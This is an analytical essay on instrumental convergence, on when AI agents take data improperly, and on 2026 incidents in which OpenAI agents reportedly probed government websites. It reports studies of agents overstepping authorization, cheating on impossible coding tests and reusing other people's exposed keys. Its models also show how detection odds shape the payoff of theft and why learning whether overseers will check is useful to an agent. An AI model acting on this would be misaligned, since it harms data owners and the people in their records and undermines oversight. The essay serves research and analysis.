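Outside such examples, the more common problem is that getting information takes time and effort and may be risky. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might well fail. He therefore distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. In defining convergence, Bostrom infers the second from the first, which Gallow thinks is a mistake.

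Perfect information about the ship is worth 20 to the original agent. A search with a one in ten chance of settling the question therefore has an expected benefit of 2, and the agent should not make it if searching lowers its payoff by 3. Good's theorem can't settle such cases, because the answer depends on the size of that loss and the chance of success.

One reply is that these drawbacks of gathering information will shrink as agents become more capable. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about what the agent wants. This is a good answer when the drawback is, say, that the agent dislikes intruding on others. It is less convincing about time, since an agent that can read a thousand pages while a person reads one gives up less time for each page. Few human researchers would have had the patience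 to scan the UN data hub, as OpenAI agents allegedly did.

Even if we know what an agent must give up to get each of two useful things, it may be impossible to predict which it will choose. Tarsney proves this with two positions that an agent might reach. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the chance that the agent ends up with an outcome it likes.

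| | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three outcomes and dislikes one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes one outcome and dislikes three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that gives it a better chance of the best. A randomly drawn agent will almost certainly choose the first position if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's three conditions on random goals allow both populations, so no ranking of every possible position by power can reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose.

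An agent may have to choose between data and compute. If it is designing a bridge, a log of past failures would help it avoid the worst designs, and an extra day of processing would help it perfect the best one. Both are useful, but which one it will seek depends on whether it has to build a safe bridge or win a design competition.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer could be in a better position than that, and near-absolute power is almost as good. He expects most maximizers to favor near-absolute power unless they already have very good prospects without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents will behave in a world of many competing parties, where none can hope for such power.

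Tarsney has power over the world in mind, but his definition also fits much smaller situations. Suppose an agent cares only about its score on a test. The answer key would let it get any score it liked, which is absolute power over everything that matters to it. Instrumental convergence might therefore predict more about an agent in a narrow test than about the same agent in an open-ended job, provided that the agent really cares only about the score.

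### From usefulness to behavior

Gallow also disputes the claim that random goals would favor the things on Bostrom's list. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random, but he disagrees with Tarsney about what counts as an outcome. Tarsney argues that free information never shrinks an agent's options. He assumes that an agent that reads a report and then takes B can get the same result as one that takes B without reading it. Gallow points out that a real agent may care how a result comes about, so he treats the two cases as different outcomes and gives each its own random value. An agent with random desires facing any two one-off acts is then as likely to prefer one as the other.

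He does find that random agents favor acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve their current desires, and acts that allow more choices later. These biases can be slight. In one of his examples with three acts, the act that leaves the least to chance is best for about 38 percent of random agents, and the act that leaves the most to chance is best for about 29 percent.

Gallow denies that these biases amount to a general tendency to seek resources or cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may leave more to chance, for instance, because the agent does not know what it will choose once its abilities have changed. An agent that wants more choices also does not necessarily want to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. A random agent may well prefer to play, since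 the safe option leaves it with no further choices in the game.

Under Gallow's assumptions, the case for information is a little stronger than the case for resources. Suppose an agent is offered a free, perfect report on whether the ship is in. There are eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent accepts the report, whether the ship is in, and whether the agent takes A or B. If each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same bell curve, about 58 percent of agents would accept the report, because they could then choose between A and B knowing whether the ship is in. The earlier calculation, in which agents did not care about the report itself, gave two-thirds. Either way, random agents tend to choose information, but nobody could predict a particular agent's choice with much confidence.

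Defenders of convergence can object to drawing goals in this way. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online explanation of the idea, makes its claim about "most compactly describable goals". The goal of making paperclips takes a few words to describe and gives no value to whether the agent read a report along the way, but Gallow's method needs a separate number for every route to every result. People usually give agents compact tasks, such as finding last year's spending on a class of medicines, and Tarsney's treatment seems more accurate for these. If a user adds "use only published sources", the route becomes part of the goal and Gallow's treatment fits better.

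The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the assumption that an agent will sacrifice almost anything else it values to get something useful. He writes that he would find money very helpful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His main target is the claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that supporting this claim requires showing that agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

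Thorstad does not think Turner's theorems show this. They concern agents that keep their options open and so avoid shutdown. Turner and his coauthors also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense, but they support this only briefly. Thorstad also distrusts counting options. If the left door in the corridor example led to a hundred nearly identical rooms, and the right door still led to three, the same kind of count would imply that 97 percent of random agents go left.

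Thorstad's own version replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the theorems are a good guide to behavior, most agents will enter Dreamland, so the danger is easy to remove. But Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same. If so, the number of states is not a good guide to how agents behave.

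Another difficulty is that the theorems compare an agent's actual values with rearrangements of them. Thorstad puts the value of helping an old woman across the street at 1 and of robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He argues that the same is true of an AI system whose training has given it a reasonable, if imperfect, grasp of morality.

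Tarsney considers a similar point about agents that dislike power-seeking for its own sake. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. This reply is much weaker for agents that companies build, because developers can try to train them to have the aversion.

Thorstad offers only weak evidence about how well developers succeed. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. How a language model answers a question about an extreme case is weaker evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a long technical task, when the harm looks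 small and nobody has raised the moral question. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face were much newer than GPT-4o and could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong.

Thorstad's conclusion about catastrophe could be entirely right even if agents often take data improperly. He admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples, and an agent that logs in with someone else's key does the same without coming anywhere near world domination.

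Training may also lead an agent to acquire things in ways that a weighing of costs and benefits would not predict. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to make this mistake, and he cites GPT-4o's answer that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. But if training did produce such a habit for data or credentials, the agent would keep collecting them long after they stopped being useful.

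In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin rejects the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. On one common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this does not specify what to compare the action with. Sharadin gives the example of a job applicant who will get the job if they write to the head of the department or the dean, but not if they write to the college president. Writing to the head guarantees the job, but makes getting it no more likely than not writing to the head, because the applicant would then write to the dean instead.

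Sharadin solves the puzzle by comparing actions in pairs. Writing to the head promotes getting the job when compared with writing to the president, but not when compared with writing to the dean. On this account, the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until we say what the agent would otherwise do. Sharadin also thinks that any general reasons agents have to acquire resources are probably very weak.

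The case for seeking information holds up fairly well against this objection, because Good's theorem already specifies the comparison as one between choosing after a free observation and choosing at once. The objection is stronger against predictions about how an agent will get its information. An agent researching drug spending is more likely to find the figure if it gets into a closed database than if it gives up, but it may be no more likely to find it that way than by writing to the statistics office.

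### Agents that may not be maximizers

The arguments so far all treat the agent as a maximizer, usually of the expected value of a single utility function. Some critics object that real AI systems do not work this way. Tarsney makes this assumption himself, but he is skeptical of the argument that heavy optimization must turn any agent into an expected-utility maximizer.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a simple version of this objection to Omohundro's chess robot. A chess program searches through chess moves, and its goal of winning has meaning only within that space. More computing power would let it search further, but it would never find the option of robbing a bank, because robbing a bank is not a chess move. The post concedes that a program whose options extended beyond chess could find such tactics,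 and compares it to a military drone that learns to play chess and then kills its opponent. This concession matters now because an agent with a browser and a command line has a very wide range of possible actions, some of which give it access to other people's systems.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a more general objection based on biology. Natural selection has given living things an inner drive to take in the food and energy they need to survive, but a language model has no such drive. If the power to its data center failed, the model would do nothing to restore it. People also select AI systems for their usefulness to others, so Heylighen expects these systems to be submissive and eager to please, and sees nothing that would make them want to compete for resources.

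Heylighen adds that even evolved values do not combine into one utility function. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without adding up everything it cares about. This response comes from one of many partly separate mechanisms, each of which deals with a different part of the animal's life. A complete utility function for the real world would have to cover so many interacting factors that no physical computer could calculate it, so Heylighen concludes that the usual scenario of convergent goals is impossible.

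Heylighen is probably right that language models don't hoard resources out of a survival instinct. But the argument for instrumental goals doesn't depend on one, as Bostrom's objection to the word "drives" already implied. Heylighen himself accepts that an AI system can form goals subordinate to the one its user gives it.

An agent doesn't need a complete utility function to notice that a file would answer its question. It might act on a rough estimate or on a habit from training. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever responses succeed. If an agent's successes in training often come from finding more data, it could learn to look for data without calculating what the data is worth. Turner extended his theorems beyond perfect maximizers, which supports a similar point about power.

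Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn both from text that people wrote. Thorstad likewise cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on the moral understanding of language models. If these writers are right, it makes little sense to assume that an agent's goals are drawn at random, and a conscientious human researcher may be a better model for its behavior than a paperclip maximizer.

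On this view, an agent would still seek information, just as a conscientious researcher does all day. The view mainly changes which means to expect. Most people ask for a file before they consider stealing it, and an agent that had learned their norms would usually do the same. But people who know the norms sometimes break them, and the text they write includes plenty of examples. Heylighen also says that the values of language models depend on context and lack the persistence that biology gives to human values. An agent might then apply a norm reliably when a user asks about it, but fail to apply it a thousand steps into a task that never mentions it.

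The two sides partly agree. Gallow finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would be valuable to an agent, and Thorstad finds it unsurprising that AI systems would seek to be in a better position to achieve their goals. Tarsney, who defends convergence, accepts that convergence may predict little when an agent's options involve trade-offs. The two sides still disagree about how strongly an agent would want more information or compute, what it would give up to get them, and whether it would keep to permitted means when other means were quicker.

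## When taking information improperly serves an agent's goal

The theorems on either side don't establish how an agent will get the information it has reason to seek. Good's theorem concerns an observation that is already available to the agent. Thorstad's point that an agent may value other things too much to sacrifice them doesn't establish how strongly it must value them to refrain from theft. Tarsney lists two further premises in the argument from convergence to catastrophe. The first is that developers cannot easily be sure, before deploying an agent, that they have trained a default tendency out of it. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities would do catastrophic harm by acting on that tendency. An agent could acquire data improperly on a small scale even if the second premise were false. An agent that weighs its options has a reason to take information if, by its own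 measure, taking it is better than every permitted alternative.

### Asking or taking

A small model with hypothetical figures shows what this comparison depends on. The agent in it maximizes expected utility, which real agents may do only roughly.

Suppose the agent researching drug spending wants an unpublished table that is worth 20 units to it. Asking the statistics office takes 2 units of time and effort, and the office agrees in half of cases, so asking is worth 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8. Taking the table without permission takes 1 unit and succeeds 90 percent of the time. There is also a 10 percent chance that somebody detects the attempt, which would set back the agent's own objective by L, so taking the table is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 − 0.1L = 17 − 0.1L. The table below varies these assumptions one at a time, and its last row covers a test worth 100 that the agent cannot pass by permitted means.

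| Situation | Best permitted option | Taking | Taking is better while L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 (ask) | 17 − 0.1L | 90 |
| Detection rises to 50 percent | 8 (ask) | 17 − 0.5L | 18 |
| Asking costs 1 and works 90 percent of the time | 17 (ask) | 17 − 0.1L | 0 |
| No permitted way to pass a test worth 100 | 0 (stop) | 89 − 0.1L | 890 |

In each row, the threshold is the advantage of taking before any penalty, divided by the chance of detection. Better detection lowers the threshold, but a good permitted route can lower it further. Once asking is as easy and reliable as taking, the advantage is zero, and any positive L favors asking, however much the information is worth.

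The threshold of 90 applies to an agent that must choose between asking and taking. An agent that can do both may ask first and take the table if the office refuses. By then it can't recover what it spent on asking, so it compares taking with stopping, and taking is better until L reaches 170. An agent with an L of 100 would therefore make a proper request and take the table even if refused. But the request might make the office more watchful. If it raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, the agent would stop after a refusal whenever L was above 34.

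### What the agent's objective has to register

The harm to the insurer and any fine a court might impose count toward L only if they reduce something the agent values. If the agent cares only about its score, and the company that runs it pays the fine, L may be zero. L may also be zero if nobody looks at the logs until the agent has finished its task and received its score. When L is zero, better detection makes no difference to the agent's choice.

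An agent might also be averse to taking things without permission, whether or not anybody finds out. If this aversion lowers the value of taking by W, taking is worth 17 − W − 0.1L. Asking is then the better option whenever W exceeds 9, even with no penalty. Without the aversion, the penalty L would have to exceed 90, or 900 if the chance of detection fell to 1 percent. An aversion of just over 9 would still be enough at that lower chance. In this model, the cooperative goals that Omohundro recommends produce W, while legal enforcement imposes L and raises the chance of detection.

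Some agents behave as though a prohibition is itself a reason to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had working credentials and the harmless task of checking a server's free disk space. The only obstacle was a notice on the server denying them permission. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes declined to continue despite a claim in its instructions that the owner had authorized the check, because it treated the server's notice as more authoritative.

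The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, and L works the same way in the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this idea on twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The models' instructions included an environmental regulation requiring certified vendors for larger purchases, and the cheapest certified vendor charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

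The experimenters then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. On Becker's account, even a small expected fine gives more reason to comply than no fine. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent, and Gemma 4's fell to 48 percent. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. Stating a penalty seems to have turned the prohibition into a price, so that a small L replaced a much larger W in the model above.

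Gemini's compliance returned to 100 percent when the instructions described a likely audit and a large fine, so it responded to the size of the expected penalty. Evidence of enforcement also had a large effect on some models. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time when the rule was neutrally worded and the fine was small, but 92 percent of the time when it also learned that another company had been fined. The experimenters ran each condition only 25 times, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. The experiment is indirect evidence about improper data acquisition, because the models were recommending vendors and had no data to steal.

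In the same experiment, the certified vendors took at least a week to deliver, while the others took two or three days. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, which made the permitted option less attractive, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in all twelve models, again with the neutrally worded rule and the small fine. An agent with a deadline may likewise lose more than the 2 in the example by waiting for the statistics office to reply.

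### A permitted route may not be enough

According to the model, an agent with a good permitted route needs only a small reason to use it, but it does need one. An agent may find more data useful even when it already has enough for the task.

For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 simulated tasks, each intended to have a permitted route that was enough to complete it and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. In one, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. An agent that oversteps also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Six of the 13 models tested completed at least 90 percent of their tasks, and those six overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Agents most often overstepped by taking more data than the task allowed, which tended to happen fairly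 early in a run, while the agent was still gathering context.

The earlier figures compare two ways of getting something the agent needs, so they don't describe this case well. Suppose that searching the mailbox improves the email by 1 and the search itself subtracts 0.1. If L and W are both zero, the agent should search, even though the email would have been adequate without the search. This also follows from Good's theorem, because the manager's mailbox is nearly free information to an agent whose objective has no term for permission.

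Some of these runs may have an innocent explanation. The limits came partly from unstated professional norms, so an agent may not have recognized that it was crossing one. The permitted route was also less dependable than intended, since a human check of 20 tasks found it feasible in only 14. Still, in 86 percent of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable. They chose the tasks to be tempting, so the rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

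### Tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly

An agent given an impossible task has no permitted route to completing it. If the drug-spending table is still worth only 20 and there is nobody to ask, the threshold for L rises from 90 to 170. The rest of the increase, from 170 to 890, comes from the higher stakes. A penalty large enough to deter an agent with a routine question from taking a table may therefore be far too small to deter an agent from taking the answers to a test it has no other way to pass.

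This calculation assumes that stopping is worth nothing. If an honest report of failure were worth 40, taking the information would be better only while L was below 490. If the report were worth 89, any positive penalty would make the agent stop. Even when a task is impossible, its designer can therefore change the agent's incentives by giving credit for truthfully reporting that it can't be done.

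In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 short programming tasks that they could not pass honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that its work would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test required. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while five other models cheated in 65 to 100 percent of theirs.

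The researchers then repeated the tasks with an added instruction to follow the specification where a test contradicted it, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict. The instruction described such a report as an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The instruction may have worked by raising the value of stopping honestly. But it also told the agents which of two conflicting requirements came first, and Ozer and Nti put more weight on that explanation. Some agents may have cheated because they thought the user really wanted the tests to pass. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also had no comparison tasks that agents could pass honestly, so it doesn't measure how much the impossibility of the tasks contributed to the cheating.

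Ozer and Nti relate the cheating to sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 theory of deviance. Merton described people who keep a goal their society approves of but turn to illegitimate means because the legitimate ones are closed to them. He thought this was more likely where a society stressed the goal more than the rules for reaching it. The original instructions had a similar imbalance, since they made passing the tests the condition for acceptance and attached no consequence to breaking the specification.

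Some attempts also included a notice telling the agents that a human auditor would review every change they made to the files. The notice made detection seem more likely but did not specify a penalty. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and in 26 of 60 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97 to 75 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. The effect was not statistically significant across the five AI models in the preregistered experiment, which excluded Kimi and Gemini. In the theoretical model, an auditor deters an agent only if discovery leaves the agent worse off, which may not have been true for some of these agents.

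None of the agents in this experiment took anyone's data. They could already read the tests, and cheating meant changing code or tests. But an agent has the same incentive when the only way to pass a test is to obtain an answer key it is not allowed to see.

### Why the theft of data is hard to notice

Most thefts leave the owner without something. Stolen money is missing from an account, and an intruder who uses a company's processors slows the company's own programs or increases its bill. But copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the owner can still open it and find nothing missing.

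When an agent copies data, the main evidence is a record of access, if the system keeps one and somebody reads it. If the agent used an employee's credential, the record may look innocent because the access will be logged under that employee's name, perhaps at a slightly odd hour. When detection is this unlikely, even a large penalty does little to deter the agent. An agent that makes thousands of requests may slow down a site or trigger an alarm, but it may need only one well-chosen file.

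Discovery also does less to undo the theft of data than the theft of processing power. A company that finds a stranger's program on its machines can shut it down and recover all its processing power. If the company finds that an agent has copied a table, it can change the passwords, but the agent may already have used the table to answer its question. Deleting one copy doesn't prove that there are no others. In the model, the agent therefore keeps the benefit of the data even when somebody detects the attempt.

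Because information can be copied without being removed, it is hard to give an agent an aversion to theft that covers it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent takes resources from a region by using up what is there, so making the agent care about the state of the region could restrain it. But an agent that cared only about leaving other people's property intact would have no objection to copying a file, because the owner still has it. The owner has nonetheless lost control over who knows its contents. If the file holds medical records, so have the patients, who may never have dealt with the agent or its user. The agent's objective has to count unauthorized access itself as a wrong, not just damage or missing property.

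### Finding what an agent has reason to learn

Before worrying about how an agent will get a piece of information, its designers might want to know whether the agent has any use for that information. A causal influence diagram, which depicts a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects, can help them find out. The points in the diagram represent the agent's decisions, its utilities, and other facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes the fact before it chooses.

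*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to test whether a fact has value of information, meaning that observing it before deciding could raise the agent's expected utility. The test applies only to facts that the decision doesn't affect, since an agent cannot observe the result of its choice before choosing.

The test requires no numbers. An earlier paper, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, sets it out as a procedure:

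1. Mark the decision and everything the agent already observes, apart from the fact being tested.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility.
3. Look for a route from that utility to the fact. The route begins by going backward along the arrows, and it can turn forward at any unmarked point. It cannot pass through a marked point, but if it reaches one while going forward, it can turn backward there.

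If there is such a route, the fact may have value of information. The last rule covers facts that become relevant to each other because of something the agent already knows. For example, a burglary and a small earthquake are normally unrelated, but either could set off an alarm. Once the agent knows the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

The 2019 paper uses the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to be fit. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't observe, but it does receive a step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity passes the test, but an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count fails because the system already has the step count.

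Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a single decision, a fact passes the test exactly when some choice of numbers would make it useful, so no better test of this kind is possible. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the result to a class of problems with several decisions, such as where to search and then what to answer.

### The data, the scorer and the overseer

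Suppose an agent has to report last year's drug spending. A scorer grades the answer, and that grade is the agent's utility. An overseer may also check how the agent got the answer.

The spending data passes the test because the true figure affects which answer will get a good mark. If the agent already has every payment record, a summary the office compiled from those records fails for the same reason as the walking estimate. This assumes the agent can do unlimited arithmetic. A real agent with limited compute might still have a reason to get the summary.

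Knowing the scorer's rule could also get the agent a better mark. The scorer may accept any answer within 5 percent of the true figure, for example, or require a certain format. If the agent's utility were being right instead of getting a good mark, there would be no arrow from the rule to the utility, and the rule would be useless to it. The scorer's answer key would still be useful, so the agent may still have a reason to look at it. The true figure determines both what the key contains and whether the agent's answer is right, so there is a path from the utility back to the figure and forward to the key.

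Information about whether the overseer will check passes the test only if being caught affects the agent's utility. In the starting case, with L equal to 200, taking is worth −3, so the agent asks and gets 8. If it could find out in advance whether anyone would detect the attempt, it would take the table in the 90 percent of cases where nobody would, and ask in the rest. Its expected utility would be 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 8 = 16.1, so the information is worth 8.1. An agent that faces no penalty but has an aversion W of 20 would ask in either case, so the same information would be worth nothing to it. Penalties that depend on detection can therefore deter an agent while also giving it a reason to study whoever might detect it.

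An agent might also gain by changing the scorer or influencing the overseer. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and it can exist wherever the arrows lead from the agent's decision to its utility through the thing it would influence. They suggest that this concept can capture the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry about advanced systems manipulating their objective or their human overseer. An earlier definition did not require that the agent's decision could reach the thing. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* that this definition overstated agents' incentives by including events that an agent could not feasibly bring about.

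A diagram is reliable only if its arrows are correct, so its author has to know the causal structure in advance. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The scorer's rule and the spending data may both pass the test even if one is worth 0.01 to the agent and the other is worth 20.

The test also cannot show which means the agent will use. To apply it, an analyst draws an arrow from the fact to the decision and asks whether the agent would be better off. The arrow is the same whether the agent bought the information, asked for it or stole it. The 2019 paper gives two examples of an agent finding a way to observe something directly, and the test does not distinguish between them. In one, a poker player peeks at an opponent's cards, and in the other, a company orders an extra market analysis. An analyst could add asking and taking to the diagram as options in an earlier decision, but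 would still need numbers to predict which the agent would choose. In the starting case, the same diagram describes an agent that would lose 50 if detected and takes the table, and one that would lose 100 and asks for it.

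## Data and compute that AI agents took without authorization

A diagram of an agent's incentives does not show whether the agent will ask for a file or steal it. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence, because many of the agents involved had ordinary research questions to answer and needed facts that were hard to get. Most of these agents came from OpenAI. Much of what the public knows about them comes from outside investigators, who found traces the agents had left on public websites. The investigators could see what an agent requested but usually not its instructions or reasoning, so they inferred the task from the requests.

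### Public data by forbidden routes

Most of the data that these agents collected was already public, and the collection was improper only because of how they got it. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, studied urlquery.net, a free service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes a report on each scan. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. The agents seem to have used the service to get around limits on their own web access.

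The earliest clear case dates from March 6, 2026, when an agent sought Thai drug-enforcement statistics. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), the agent first requested the data directly, then tried increasingly unusual methods as each one failed. Weaker evidence from November 2025 concerns requests for Thai government statistics and historical data on theme parks.

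Transluce's two reports describe hacking attempts against five providers of public data. The table lists them by date. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a report by the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, is the source for what the agents were trying to get from Data USA and the Australian institute.

| Provider | Dates in 2026 | Data sought | Result |
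|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | May 25–26 | Unknown | Apparent failure |
| Data USA, a portal for US government data | May 28 | University statistics | Apparent failure |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | Apparent failure |
| US Department of Education, civil rights data | June 17 | School statistics | Failure |
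| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Prescription statistics | A firewall stopped the attack, but the agents got a public file from another server |

At the New Mexico library, Data USA and the Australian institute, the agents first tried to retrieve the data by ordinary means and looked for weaknesses only after running into errors. This behavior could come from an agent that weighs asking for data against taking it, or from one that has learned to try another method whenever one fails. Cable and colleagues describe the activity at these three sites as minor and found no evidence that the agents had exploited a weakness. They link the Data USA and Australian attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

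The Australian file came from a server that the institute uses to test its website before publication. Majid and colleagues reconstructed a program that opened a spreadsheet of monthly prescriptions on that server, filtered the rows, and averaged twelve values in each. The program looks like the work of an agent answering a narrow statistical question. The agents attempted an intrusion and obtained open data through a route they were forbidden to use.

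The agents' task is clearest in the Department of Education case. Cable and colleagues matched the requests to a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find obscure facts online. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counselors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in the 2017–2018 school year. Answering it requires only eight figures, two for each state, but the agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's website in one day.

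More than 10,000 of those requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 percent of the tagged requests used search settings that fit the question. Cable and colleagues conclude that the agents probably had not been asked to hack anything and that someone was grading them on whether they could find the information. During this activity, an agent sent a crude request that could have made a badly protected database return more records than it should. The attempt failed, and the department said it had observed no impact on its services. Even without that attempt, 200,000 requests for so few figures would be hard to call ordinary reading, although many copies of an agent may have been working on the question at once.

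In the Canadian case, 13 of the agents' 899 requests carried attack payloads, meaning input designed to make a system do something its owner did not intend. RTVI's *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты* reports that the archive's search service answered the attacks with an empty record page. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though they found the same interest in obscure facts and the same use of a Portuguese web archive as in activity they do attribute to the company.

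The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said there was no indication that anyone had breached government systems, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada, says U.S. research group* (2026). The Centre was still looking into the reports at the time. OpenAI said only that it knew of its models trying to reach publicly available information on Canadian government sites, according to Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*.

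Hacking attempts were a small part of what Transluce found. Agents also used aggressive methods short of hacking on the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states.

Asymmetric Security looked at a wider range of sites in a 48-hour investigation that used only publicly available records. Its preliminary count was 55 websites that OpenAI software tried to scrape between March and September 20, and most of the data was public (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). The sites included those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the International Energy Agency, and the Mayo Clinic.

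Smalley writes that the agents accessed data from the 55 sites, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI's runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) says that they probed them. Majid and colleagues also use "probing" for the CDC, the energy agency and the clinic. It is therefore safer to treat 55 as the number of sites the agents approached than as the number of organizations that lost control of data.

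Majid and colleagues found that agents had also reached test versions of websites at the Australian institute, Data USA, the health research institute IHME, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. Test servers are not meant for visitors, even if nothing blocks access and the same files are on the public site.

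Agents also searched Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, for files that could have revealed how its software worked. The investigators found no sign that the agents succeeded. The agents would have learned little about the climate from such files, which, like a credential, would mainly have been useful for reaching something else.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, another of the 55, said that no private information had been accessed. OpenAI told the Financial Times that most of the activity it was reviewing involved "routine research tasks", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The evidence about prescriptions, school counselors and divorces supports that description. But the objections to these agents concern their methods, which can be unusual even when the task is routine.

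### Credentials that belonged to someone else

In the FBI case, the agents again used other people's credentials to get public data. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had searched the open web for exposed keys and used them to retrieve figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. One key came from an obscure page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the agents had gotten around restrictions on automated visitors but had not hacked a private FBI database.

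The researchers also noted that almost anyone could obtain such a key. A person with the same question would therefore have had a good, permitted way to answer it. An agent may have found it harder to apply for a key, but it could still have asked its user for one or reported that it needed one.

The case was not harmless, even though the statistics were public. DeGraff also linked the agents to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where they had requested the address of a single campus news item tens of thousands of times. In the process, they wrote their FBI queries and one user's key into a log that anyone could read. The key had already been exposed through its owner's carelessness or bad luck, and the agents exposed it again.

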